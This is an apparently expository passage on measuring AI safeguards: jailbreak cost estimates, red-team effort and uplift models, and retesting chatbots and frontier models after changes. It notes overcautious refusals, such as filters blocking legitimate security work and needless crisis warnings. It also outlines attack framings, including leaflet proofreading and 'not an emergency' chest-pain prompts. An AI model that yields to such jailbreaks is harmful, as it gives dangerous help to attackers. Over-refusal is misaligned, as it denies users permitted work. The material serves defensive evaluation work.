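The average cost is the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Sixty-three jailbreaks at $58 each imply a bill of about $3,700 for Grok. But a real attacker needs only one and can stop after finding it, and ten near-copies of one jailbreak are less useful than ten different ones. The estimate for a systematic attacker takes account of both points:

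estimated cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

In this estimate, the attacker first tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A surviving candidate gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in five survives the screening. Each candidate then takes an average of 8 + (0.2 × 95) = 27 attempts. If one candidate in 50 is universal and the correction is 1.5, the total cost is $0.05 × 27 × 50 × 1.5, or about $101. Without screening, every candidate would need all 103 attempts, raising the cost to about $386.

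The two measures can rank domains differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost of attacking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, the lowest of any domain. In the estimate for a systematic attacker, cyber costs $206, more than any other domain in which the random search succeeded. The correction for near-duplicates may explain part of the reversal.

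The cost estimates are much more reliable as a ranking of the models than as prices. When Timm and colleagues changed the settings of the systematic estimate, the median cost for Grok ranged from $120 to $925, but the order of the models stayed the same. The estimates are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's time.

#### What the lower bound means

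A search that finds no working attack sets no upper limit on the cost of finding one, but it can be used to estimate a lower limit. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen candidates works, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such candidates would work. At that rate, an attacker would need to test about 333 candidates on average to find one that works. Timm and colleagues use this rule to calculate a lower limit of $14,200.

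They describe the bound as the least an attacker would have to spend, but it applies to the average cost. If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. The bound also covers only random search through this pool. It is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether a new version of either has improved.

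#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that none of these known or easily discovered jailbreaks can reliably get dangerous help from their models. The standard relies on defences that other developers already use in their products, so failing it is strong evidence of a fixable weakness. Passing is much weaker evidence of security, since the standard leaves out adaptive attacks.

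The test works well as a pass mark for comparing companies, and FAR.AI has also used it to compare two versions of Grok. It is less useful to a developer whose earlier model already had no universal jailbreaks, because the count can't fall below zero. That developer needs harder attacks or a finer measure, such as the average share of requests each combination works on.

### Finding an attack and reusing it

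The effort needed to find a jailbreak is an upper limit on the effort most attackers need, because they can copy one that someone else has found. In the hijacking contest, CAISI and its partners found families of attacks that worked across many models and scenarios. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. A company building a fixed attack set will therefore test its system harder with attacks that have succeeded against a strong model than with attacks that have succeeded only against weak ones.

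Anthropic scores these kinds of effort separately in a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, published in July 2026. Two of the scale's four scores measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure effort. Discoverability is how easily someone can obtain the technique, and ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. A jailbreak that took a specialist months to find gets the lowest discoverability score while it stays secret and the highest once it is public, even though the model hasn't changed. Other developers may adopt something similar. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also considers how easy a jailbreak is to deploy.

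### Turning hours of work into estimated risk

None of these measures shows whether an attack takes enough effort to deter people. In their hypothetical safety case, Clymer and colleagues try to determine this by measuring how long red-teamers take to get past the safeguards and estimating how many would-be attackers would persist that long.

#### Time spent and requests fulfilled

Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to these requests, in any order, while the developer plots the number fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer then combines the red-teamers' curves and extends them to estimate how many requests would be fulfilled with more time.

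Average effort per request can hide large differences between requests. Suppose a red-teamer gets nowhere for 40 hours, finds a universal jailbreak, and fulfils 50 requests in the next five hours. The average is 54 minutes per request, but the first request took more than 40 hours and the rest took about six minutes each. A developer that reported only the average would make the safeguards look weaker than they are against someone who needs one answer. It would also hide how little the safeguards would slow down someone who gets the jailbreak from a friend.

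#### Testing account bans separately

Account bans add to the effort an attack takes, but enforcing them during the test leaves red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and makes their results vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the accounts open, telling red-teamers each time they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty to their score. Another team sets the penalty by working out how long it takes to get a new account past the company's identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

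If the red-teamer in the example would have been banned six times before finding the jailbreak, and a new account takes five hours, the search counts as 40 + (6 × 5), or 70 hours. If the company tightens its identity checks so that a new account takes 12 hours, the figure rises to 112. The company can estimate the effect of the change without repeating the red-team exercise, though real attackers might respond by being more careful and getting banned less often.

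#### The uplift model

Uplift is the extra risk that an AI assistant creates compared with a world in which nobody has released it. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk in each case and subtract:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

uplift = risk with the protected assistant − risk with no assistant

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they are willing to work. Safeguards lower that chance by using up some of the attacker's time. If every hour of useful work with the assistant requires another hour spent evading safeguards, someone with four months achieves what would have taken two months with an unprotected assistant.

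This simplified example uses invented numbers. Each year, 100 novices try to shut down a hospital's computers, and each success causes $5 million in damage. The percentages are each person's chance of success.

| Time each person will spend | People | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Safeguards double the time needed | Safeguards quadruple the time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60 | 0% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
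| 4 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 8 months | 10 | 4% | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | **100** | **0.7** | **7.4** | **2.8** | **0.7** |
| **Uplift, in successes a year** | | | **6.7** | **2.1** | **0** |
| **Uplift, in damage a year** | | | **$33.5 million** | **$10.5 million** | **$0** |

Safeguards that double the time needed reduce the uplift by 69%, and safeguards that quadruple it remove the uplift entirely, because a novice would do just as well without the assistant. This holds even though the red team can still break them. A developer that aimed for an attack success rate of zero might therefore spend heavily on protection that didn't reduce this risk any further.

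#### Which inputs are expert judgements

The red team measures only the time spent evading safeguards, and experts supply the rest. Even the red team's measurement involves some judgement, in the ban penalty and the extended curve.

- From their own knowledge, they estimate how many people will try each year, how long those people will persist, how often they would succeed without the assistant, and how much damage a success would do.
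- With help from tests of the model's capabilities, they estimate how often people would succeed with an unprotected assistant and how many requests a novice would make in a given time.

These estimates can easily affect the result more than the measurements do. If 300 people tried each year instead of 100, the uplift with the weaker safeguards would rise from $10.5 million to $31.5 million without any change in the red team's results. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, which would be wrong if a capable assistant encouraged people to try who otherwise wouldn't have. It further assumes that novices ask for the same things in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving them time.

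The model is more dependable for comparing two versions than for deciding whether either is safe enough. The number of attempts and the damage per success appear in both estimates, so they cancel out when a developer calculates the percentage change in uplift. The 69% reduction would be the same with 10 attempts a year or 10,000, though it would still depend on the estimated chances of success and on how long people persist. An absolute limit on harm depends on every input, and the safety case's rules for responding after release rely on such a limit.

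### Fixed sets, human teams and adaptive search

| Method | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Low once someone has written it | High, because every version gets identical prompts | Only known attacks, which developers may already have patched |
| Human team | High, and it rises with every hour | Low, because people learn and teams change | Can find new kinds of attack, but unevenly |
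| Adaptive search by a program | Often high against a strong system | Moderate; testers can rerun the program with the same budget, but it won't produce the same prompts | Deep on one system, within the methods that the program can use |

FAR.AI's combinations are a very large fixed set, since the attacks don't change in response to the system. Going by the cost estimates, a random search through 1,000 of them cost a few thousand dollars for each of the two weaker models. A developer could run a search like that on every major release. A small company such as the pharmacy chain would learn more from 50 attacks on its own forbidden goals, which would cost almost nothing.

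Human contests have a much greater reach and cost more. Gray Swan has paid over $1 million in prizes since September 2024. In its contest in the second half of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once. Five testers drawn at random from that group would have had a 22% chance of including no one who succeeded. A small team's failure to find a problem can therefore reflect the testers' ability more than the system's security, so a company should record its testers' experience as well as their hours.

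Adaptive programs fall between these methods. They can try far more variations than a person and, unlike a fixed set, adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because a separate search for each model and request would have cost too much in a test this large. They also note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from a method poorly suited to finding those models' remaining weaknesses.

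If a red team logs when each attack succeeded, and not just the total number of successes, it can compare versions that were attacked for different lengths of time. For example, if the pharmacy's red team attacked the old chatbot for 40 hours and the new one for 10, the chain can count only the successes from the first 10 hours on the old version.

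## Testing again after the change

The pharmacy chain's second version missed two of its pass marks. It still suggested home treatment for some urgent symptoms, and it refused too many harmless requests. The chain left the first version on its website while its engineers built a third. They kept the rule about claimed professions and added an instruction telling the chatbot to send anyone with urgent symptoms to emergency services. They also replaced the output filter, which only checked for forbidden words, with one that checks the whole conversation.

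### Four parts of a retest

In a thorough retest, testers repeat the original test, attack the changed system in new ways, check hazards that the change wasn't meant to affect, and send harmless requests. The results for the third version might look like this.

| Part | What the chain runs | First version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 400 plain questions | 20 violations | 6 violations |
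| Original test | 50 fixed attacks | 24 successes | 3 successes |
| New attacks | "Please proofread this dosing leaflet", 20 attempts | 7 successes | 6 successes |
| New attacks | Chest pain that "isn't an emergency", 20 attempts | 1 success | 9 successes |
| Other hazards | 100 requests for another customer's details | 2 violations | 2 violations |
| Other hazards | 100 questions about supplements | 3 false claims | 11 false claims |
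| Harmless requests | 200 requests | 6 refusals | 8 refusals |

Only rerunning the original test under the same conditions allows a direct comparison with the baseline. In this case, the known failures have become less frequent. But the test doesn't cover weaknesses outside its original items, and engineers who have seen the attacks may have tuned the chatbot to those particular attacks.

Running the first version again alongside the third is safer than reusing the first version's old figures. The pharmacy rents its model from a supplier, who may have updated it since the baseline. If a rerun of the first version now produced 14 violations instead of 20, the chain's own changes could account for only 8 of the 14 violations that had disappeared between the baseline and the third version. Developers face this problem with their own models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report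 for a family of three models, compares them with recent snapshots of older models and warns that the older models' scores may differ slightly from those in previous cards.

New attacks show whether a change has moved the problem somewhere else. The pharmacy's red team studies how the third version behaves and finds two ways round it. Asking the chatbot to proofread a leaflet full of doses works about equally well on both versions, so the original test missed a weakness that was already there. The chest-pain attack rarely works on the first version but often works on the third, because the new instruction covers urgent symptoms and the customer has said that these aren't urgent. The team can tell the old weakness from the new one only because it also ran both attacks on the first version.

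These figures don't show which version is harder to attack overall, because the team designed both attacks against the third version. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks designed for one model succeeded far more often than existing attacks. For a fair comparison, the red team would need equal time to design attacks for each version.

Retesting the other hazards can reveal side effects. Nobody meant to change the chatbot's answers about supplements, but the old filter had happened to block phrases such as "cures arthritis". The chain can't test every hazard after every edit, so it should start with the ones the changed component handles, though a filter that checks every answer could affect any of them.

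Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly but stayed within the chain's limit of 10. The new instruction might also make answers less useful without causing refusals, for example by leading the chatbot to add an emergency warning to an answer about hay fever. Reviewers can catch this by reading both versions' answers to the same harmless requests, without knowing which version wrote which, and choosing the more useful answer to each.

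### Separating changes that ship together

The chain now knows that the third version makes more false claims about supplements, but not which of the two changes to undo. Its engineers can find out by testing the changes separately and together.

| | Violations in 400 | Violations on urgent symptoms | False claims about supplements in 100 | Refusals in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change (second version) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
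| New instruction only | 5 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| New filter only | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Both changes (third version) | 6 | 0 | 11 | 8 |

The instruction removed the violations on urgent symptoms, though it also caused three more refusals. The filter prevented nine refusals but let through eight more false claims. The chain should therefore keep the instruction and repair the filter.

The number of combinations doubles with each change, so testing every combination of five changes would take 32 runs. Testing the finished version and then retesting it with each change removed in turn takes only six. This method can mislead when safeguards overlap. If two filters catch the same unsafe answers, removing either one makes no difference, and the team might conclude that it needs neither.

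Some systems change during testing. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer adds new jailbreaks to its training data and updates the model and its filters every 24 hours. A red team that works for several weeks is therefore attacking a different system each day. Clymer and colleagues suggest evaluating this patching separately, as they do with account bans. For a before-and-after comparison, a developer could freeze both versions with patching switched off, then measure how long a reported jailbreak keeps working once patching is back on.

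OpenAI's tests of whether a coding agent overwrites a user's work show how hard it can be to separate the effects of training from those of instructions. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, then trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data without those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on finishing the task without overwriting anything. That is reassuring for customers, who use each model as deployed. To learn what the training contributed, OpenAI would have to run both models with and without the instructions.

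### When the policy changes

Suppose the chain's pharmacists decide, while the third version is in testing, that naming a maximum daily dose should count as a violation after all. Reviewers then have to use the new rule both to relabel the first version's stored responses and to judge the third version's.

| Violations in 400 responses | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 20 | 32 |
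| Third version | 6 | 15 |

Comparing versions within a column shows the change in behaviour, a fall of 70% under the old rule and 53% under the new one. If the chain compared the first version under the old rule with the third under the new rule, it would report a fall from 20 to 15, or 25%, and hide most of its progress. If the new rule were looser than the old one, the same comparison would exaggerate the progress.

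Relabelling works only if the chain has kept the full text of every response. A spreadsheet of old verdicts isn't enough, because nobody can tell from it which of the 380 answers marked acceptable named a maximum dose. The reviewers also shouldn't know which version produced each response, since they may expect the newer one to be better.

The stored responses may still be of little use for testing the new rule. The chain wrote its 400 questions before anyone cared about maximum doses, and few of them cover the subject. It needs to write new questions and send them to the first version as well as the new one. This is a good reason to keep an old version working for some time after replacing it.

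Labels can stop matching a policy even when the policy stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 94.3% of responses from the previous model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, were free of disallowed hateful content, compared with only 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policy permits such translations. It published the score with an explanatory note. Fully correcting the comparison would require relabelling every model's responses, because the older models may have lost points in the same way.

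A company should also investigate surprising improvements as carefully as surprising declines. If it looks for labelling errors only when a score drops, it will remove the errors that count against the new version and leave those that count in its favour.

Changing a test's categories can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its hate and harassment tests because they overlapped. The merged test starts a new series, so GPT-5.5's scores of 86.8% for hate and 82.2% for harassment can't serve as its baseline. OpenAI also renamed its violence test "gore" but kept the test the same, so its scores continue the old series. OpenAI warns that scores from outside the new card are generally unsuitable for direct comparison because policies, graders and datasets change.

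### When the judge or the benchmark changes

If the chain replaces its judge, it should give the old and new judges the same stored responses from both versions of the chatbot. Humans can then check the cases where the judges disagree. This takes little extra work because nobody has to run the chatbot again.

Test results can depend heavily on the scoring rule. On OpenAI's HealthBench, which measures how well and how safely models answer health questions, long answers can earn more points because they have more chances to include something on the marking scheme. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI began adjusting for length and recalculated the scores of older models. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points to shorter answers.

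| Model | Average answer | Score without adjustment | Score with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 characters | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 characters | 64.2 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.1 scored 1.1 points better than GPT-5 without the adjustment and 6.8 points worse with it. OpenAI published both sets of scores, so readers can see that the new scoring rule reversed the order. Comparing GPT-5's unadjusted score with GPT-5.1's adjusted one would show a drop of 12.2 points, nearly twice the drop when both scores are adjusted.

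A new benchmark needs more work than a new judge, because testers have to run both the old and new benchmarks on at least two versions of the system. Testing only one version might show that the new benchmark is 15 points harder, but not whether the gap is the same for every version. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak test, which had inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, with one in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation. The new test is closer to what attackers do, but earlier models' scores on the old test can't be used as a baseline for it.

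Changing its measurement method can also prevent a company from checking its own predictions. In April 2026 OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content in real use. By July OpenAI had changed its measurement process so much that it couldn't fairly compare those estimates with what had happened. Running the old process for one more release would probably have avoided this.

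### What should trigger a retest

Any change to the policy or the safeguards is a reason to test again. A system can also become less safe without being changed, because attackers learn new methods and people start using it differently. The AI Security Institute therefore recommends in its Principles that developers plan regular reassessments from the start and adopt better testing techniques as they become available. Under its outline of the Principles, developers choose how often to reassess.

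Improvements in attack techniques make it harder to compare results over time. If the pharmacy's red team breaks the chatbot more often in September than it did in March, the chatbot may be weaker or the team may have become better at attacking it. Running September's attacks on March's version would help show which.

GovAI recommends that developers report how they reassess and update their safeguards when new findings emerge. That would let outsiders see whether a finding led to a retest or just a patch. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 9 of 12 published policies addressed how often to run evaluations, though that doesn't necessarily mean they committed to retesting after every change.

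Clymer and colleagues go further and connect each test result to a decision. Their hypothetical developer follows three rules.

1. Before deployment, it tests the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. During deployment, it keeps testing the safeguards. The red team can spend months on the search, and it can look for jailbreaks online or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker might.
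3. If the tests predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

The third rule depends on a forecast because a developer that waited until the risk crossed the threshold would act too late. Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to turn the assistant's help into harm. They call the one-month limit arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too long if someone could cause large-scale harm within days. They also suggest that developers rehearse their response before release.

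A month would be far too long for the pharmacy. One bad answer about chest pain could kill a customer the same day, so the chain should be able to restore an earlier version within hours and do the full retest afterwards. For routine monitoring, it could run a small sample of questions every week and save the full four-part retest for changes to its instructions or filters, updates from its supplier, and reports of new attacks.

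### OpenAI's October 2025 changes for sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) documents a policy change from revising the written rules to retesting the model. The company revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, to make explicit, among other things, that they should support users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and trained ChatGPT's default model on them. More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, for example by writing ideal answers or rating responses.

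OpenAI measured the result in three ways. It estimated the change in real conversations, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each hazard, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge over 1,800 responses. The first two methods compared the version released on 3 October with the one from 15 August. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model. The falls shown in the table for the automated tests were calculated from percentages that OpenAI published.

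| Hazard | Responses following the rules in automated tests, August to October | Fall in failures on those tests | Estimated fall in failures in real use | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 97% | 94% | About 80% | 42% |

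All three methods showed an improvement for every hazard, which is stronger evidence than any one of them could provide. But the sizes of the improvements aren't comparable, because the methods used different conversations and judges, and the last column also uses a different baseline. The clinicians' verdicts are also uncertain, since the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of responses.

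The estimates from real use also depend on which conversations OpenAI detects. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, and OpenAI has to find those messages automatically before it can judge the replies. If its detector picked up milder conversations in October than in August, the failure rate would have fallen even with an identical model. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can significantly affect its figures for such rare events. For self-harm, the 65% also includes the effect of other safeguards that the company introduced alongside the new model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the training alone.

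The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how to create a baseline after a model has launched. OpenAI had no tests for emotional reliance or for psychosis and mania when it released the August version. It wrote them later and ran them on both that version and the updated one.

However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which gives any new version an advantage. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of all questions, and their failures are independent. On a test made up only of the first version's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally safe. This effect may have exaggerated the jump from 27% to 92%, but the improvement in real use suggests that it doesn't explain the whole jump.

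OpenAI also checked hazards that it hadn't targeted. The share of responses without disallowed content rose in eight of the nine other categories and fell in the ninth, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%.

The retest was weaker on new attacks. OpenAI applied known jailbreaks to requests about crime, violence, abuse and sexual content, none of which tested the behaviour it had just changed. It came closer to testing that behaviour against new attacks with a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in these conversations.

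The addendum reports no refusal results for harmless requests. A model that answered a question about a sad song with a crisis line number could still do well on every mental-health test OpenAI reported.

OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the standard tests for future releases, so later changes will have a baseline. It also warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with these. By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting results from tests with simulated users, in which the conversation develops in response to the model. These tests score every reply in a conversation, whereas the standard tests score only the last.

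### OpenAI's May 2026 changes for risks that build up

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later change in the same area. A request that looks ordinary on its own can look worrying after an earlier sign of distress, so OpenAI updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would connect the two within a conversation. It also added safety summaries to carry this context into later conversations. A separate model writes these short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

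In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively, on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind these percentages. An improvement of 50% could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten unsafe. If OpenAI meant percentage points, it could also mean a rise from 40% to 90%.

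This time OpenAI did test ordinary conversations. It compared replies written with and without safety summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This isolates the effect of the summaries, but any needless caution from the new training would have appeared in both sets of replies. User preference also measures needless caution less directly than a refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. OpenAI's account has no results for new attacks or for untargeted hazards.

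### An unfinished retest of GPT-5.5

When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, its red team found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that a configuration problem prevented the Institute from verifying whether the final version worked. The public therefore has no independent evidence that the update succeeded.

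FAR.AI later tested GPT-5.5 with its own pool of attacks, and Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in any domain, including cyber. OpenAI's update may have worked, or the fixed pool of attacks may have been too weak to find what a specialist had found in six hours. Running the Institute's original jailbreak on the final version would have been the obvious way to find out.

In OpenAI's biology testing, expert red-teamers could get harmful answers out of the model itself. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration, which includes filters around the model, blocked all the serious jailbreaks that the testers had found and verified. This test repeated the original attacks on the changed system, so it doesn't show how the final configuration would fare against attacks that the same experts designed for it.

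### GPT-5.6 and simulated deployment

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a good method for finding unintended changes. It took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, whose users let it use their data to improve its models, and removed the final reply from each. It then generated a new reply with each model and had a program label both sets. Because OpenAI regenerated GPT-5.5's replies too, flaws in the process should affect both models and largely cancel out in the comparison.

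OpenAI predicted that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same. Two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Disallowed sexual content rose from about 50 to 70 replies in 100,000, and disallowed mental health replies fell from about 30 to 20. Testing only mental health would have shown the improvement but missed the increase in sexual content.

To check the simulation's accuracy, OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real conversations. The typical category was off by a factor of 1.2. Even with perfect labels, the method can't show how a conversation would have gone if GPT-5.6 Sol had written every reply, because GPT-5.5 wrote the earlier ones.

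OpenAI also attacked the new system with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It plans to continue the search during deployment. The company says it will reproduce and mitigate any reported jailbreak, then retest.

The effect on harmless use is harder to judge from the figures. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those of previous models. Because that category can include legitimate work, a filter that stopped ten times as many legitimate security researchers could produce a similar figure. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can get in the way of harmless users and lets them retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

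### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

Outside testers can compare two versions of a model without the developer's help. FAR.AI ran its random and expert-chosen attacks on xAI's Grok 4.3 and then on its successor, Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues found that the number of universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's attacks fell from ten to zero. In the chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber domains, the number stayed about the same or rose. Under random search, Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks in total than Grok 4.3.

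A single score for the two models would have been misleading, because xAI's safeguards would have seemed fixed if judged only on biology and worse if judged only on the random-search total. The pattern is consistent with work aimed specifically at biology, but FAR.AI can't confirm this because an outsider can't switch off xAI's changes one at a time.

The fall to zero also depends on the judge's accuracy. FAR.AI's judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other domain. The human-labelled sample behind that figure included responses from Grok 4.3 but none from Grok 4.5. If Grok 4.5 words its harmful answers in ways the judge misses more often, some of the ten may still work. Labelling a few dozen of the new version's biology responses by hand would help rule this out.

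FAR.AI repeated the original attacks and covered domains other than biology, the one that improved, but it didn't design new attacks for Grok 4.5. It didn't test harmless requests either, so the improvement in biology may have come with needless refusals.

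## Telling a real improvement from noise

The pharmacy chain's second version gave 8 unsafe answers to 400 questions, and its third version gave 6. Chatbots don't answer a question the same way every time, and a different 400 questions would have been slightly easier or harder, so a difference of two is almost no evidence of improvement. To measure its next change properly, the chain writes 1,000 harder prompts, each about a different situation, and runs them on the old and new versions. The old version gives 120 unsafe answers and the new one gives 90.

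| | New version safe | New version violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| **Old version violates** | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| **Total** | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The change fixed 50 prompts and broke 20 that had been safe, a net fall of 30, or 3 percentage points.

### Comparing the versions prompt by prompt

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (strictly 1.96) either side of the estimate. If the chain treats the two runs as separate samples, the calculation is:

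standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 1,000) = 1.4 points

The interval for the fall then runs from 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the improvement could be large or close to nothing.

But both versions faced the same prompts. A paired comparison uses this by giving each prompt a score of 1 if the change fixed it, −1 if the change broke it and 0 if the result stayed the same. The average score is still 3 points, but the standard error is smaller:

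standard error = √((share fixed + share broken − fall²) ÷ prompts) = √((0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) ÷ 1,000) = 0.8 points

Pairing narrows the interval to between 1.4 and 4.6 points. Some prompts are hard for both versions and most are easy for both, and pairing cancels out these differences in difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions, since it requires no extra data.

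The same table can be used to test whether the improvement is noise. If the change had no effect, each of the 70 prompts whose result changed would have been equally likely to improve or worsen, like a coin toss. Seventy coin tosses would split 50–20 or more unevenly less than once in 2,000 tries.

The two totals are not enough for this calculation. If the change had fixed 100 prompts and broken 70, violations would still have fallen from 120 to 90, but the standard error would have been 1.3 points, nearly as large as without pairing. When a company publishes only its rates, readers can use a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). On many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score, which here would be 1.0 points. Wang derived the rule mostly from tests of ability such as coding and mathematics, so it is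 only a rough guide for safety tests.

### Reading the 20 new failures

A net fall in failures can hide serious harm. The 50 fixed prompts might all concern doses of hay fever tablets, while in one of the 20 new failures the new version tells a customer with chest pain to lie down. A pharmacist should read all 20 next to the old version's answers. If 14 of them mention insulin, the change has probably broken something specific that the engineers can repair.

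If the failures have nothing in common, many of them may be due to chance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open-weight models, five times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the least random setting, between 5% and 12% of requests received different verdicts from the judge across the five runs, depending on the model. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. The judge itself caused some of these differences, including at least 9 of the 81 changed verdicts for one model at temperature 0.

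The chain can measure the noise in its results by running the old version twice, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls a null test. Suppose the second run appears to fix 24 prompts and break 22, though nothing has changed. Chance could then explain all 20 of the new version's new failures, but not all 50 of its fixes.

To find out which failures are real, engineers can run each of the 70 prompts whose results changed ten more times on both versions. A prompt that fails nine times on the new version and never on the old one shows a real regression. If a prompt fails three times on each, its original result changed by chance. They should leave the original answers out of these counts, because those answers determined which prompts to recheck.

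### Repeated answers and related prompts

Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from the chatbot's randomness. In an example from Miller, two answers per prompt cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts.

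Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers therefore works well with pairing, which compares the models question by question. Without either method, two typical models would have to differ by 11 points on a 164-question coding test to be distinguishable. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

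Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for sampling several answers to each question. It changes the system under test, and Miller shows that it may turn randomness in the answers into variation between questions, which repeated answers can't reduce.

A prompt that fails once is likely to fail again, so ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts are not 10,000 independent results. The chain should average the ten results for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages.

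Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the usual formula gave for a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice what it gave for a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages. Suppose the chain's 1,000 prompts were really 100 questions, each in ten wordings. If the changes in results had a correlation of one-third between wordings of the same question, the standard error would double. The interval would then run from −0.3 to 6.3 points, and because it includes zero, the improvement would no longer be clear.

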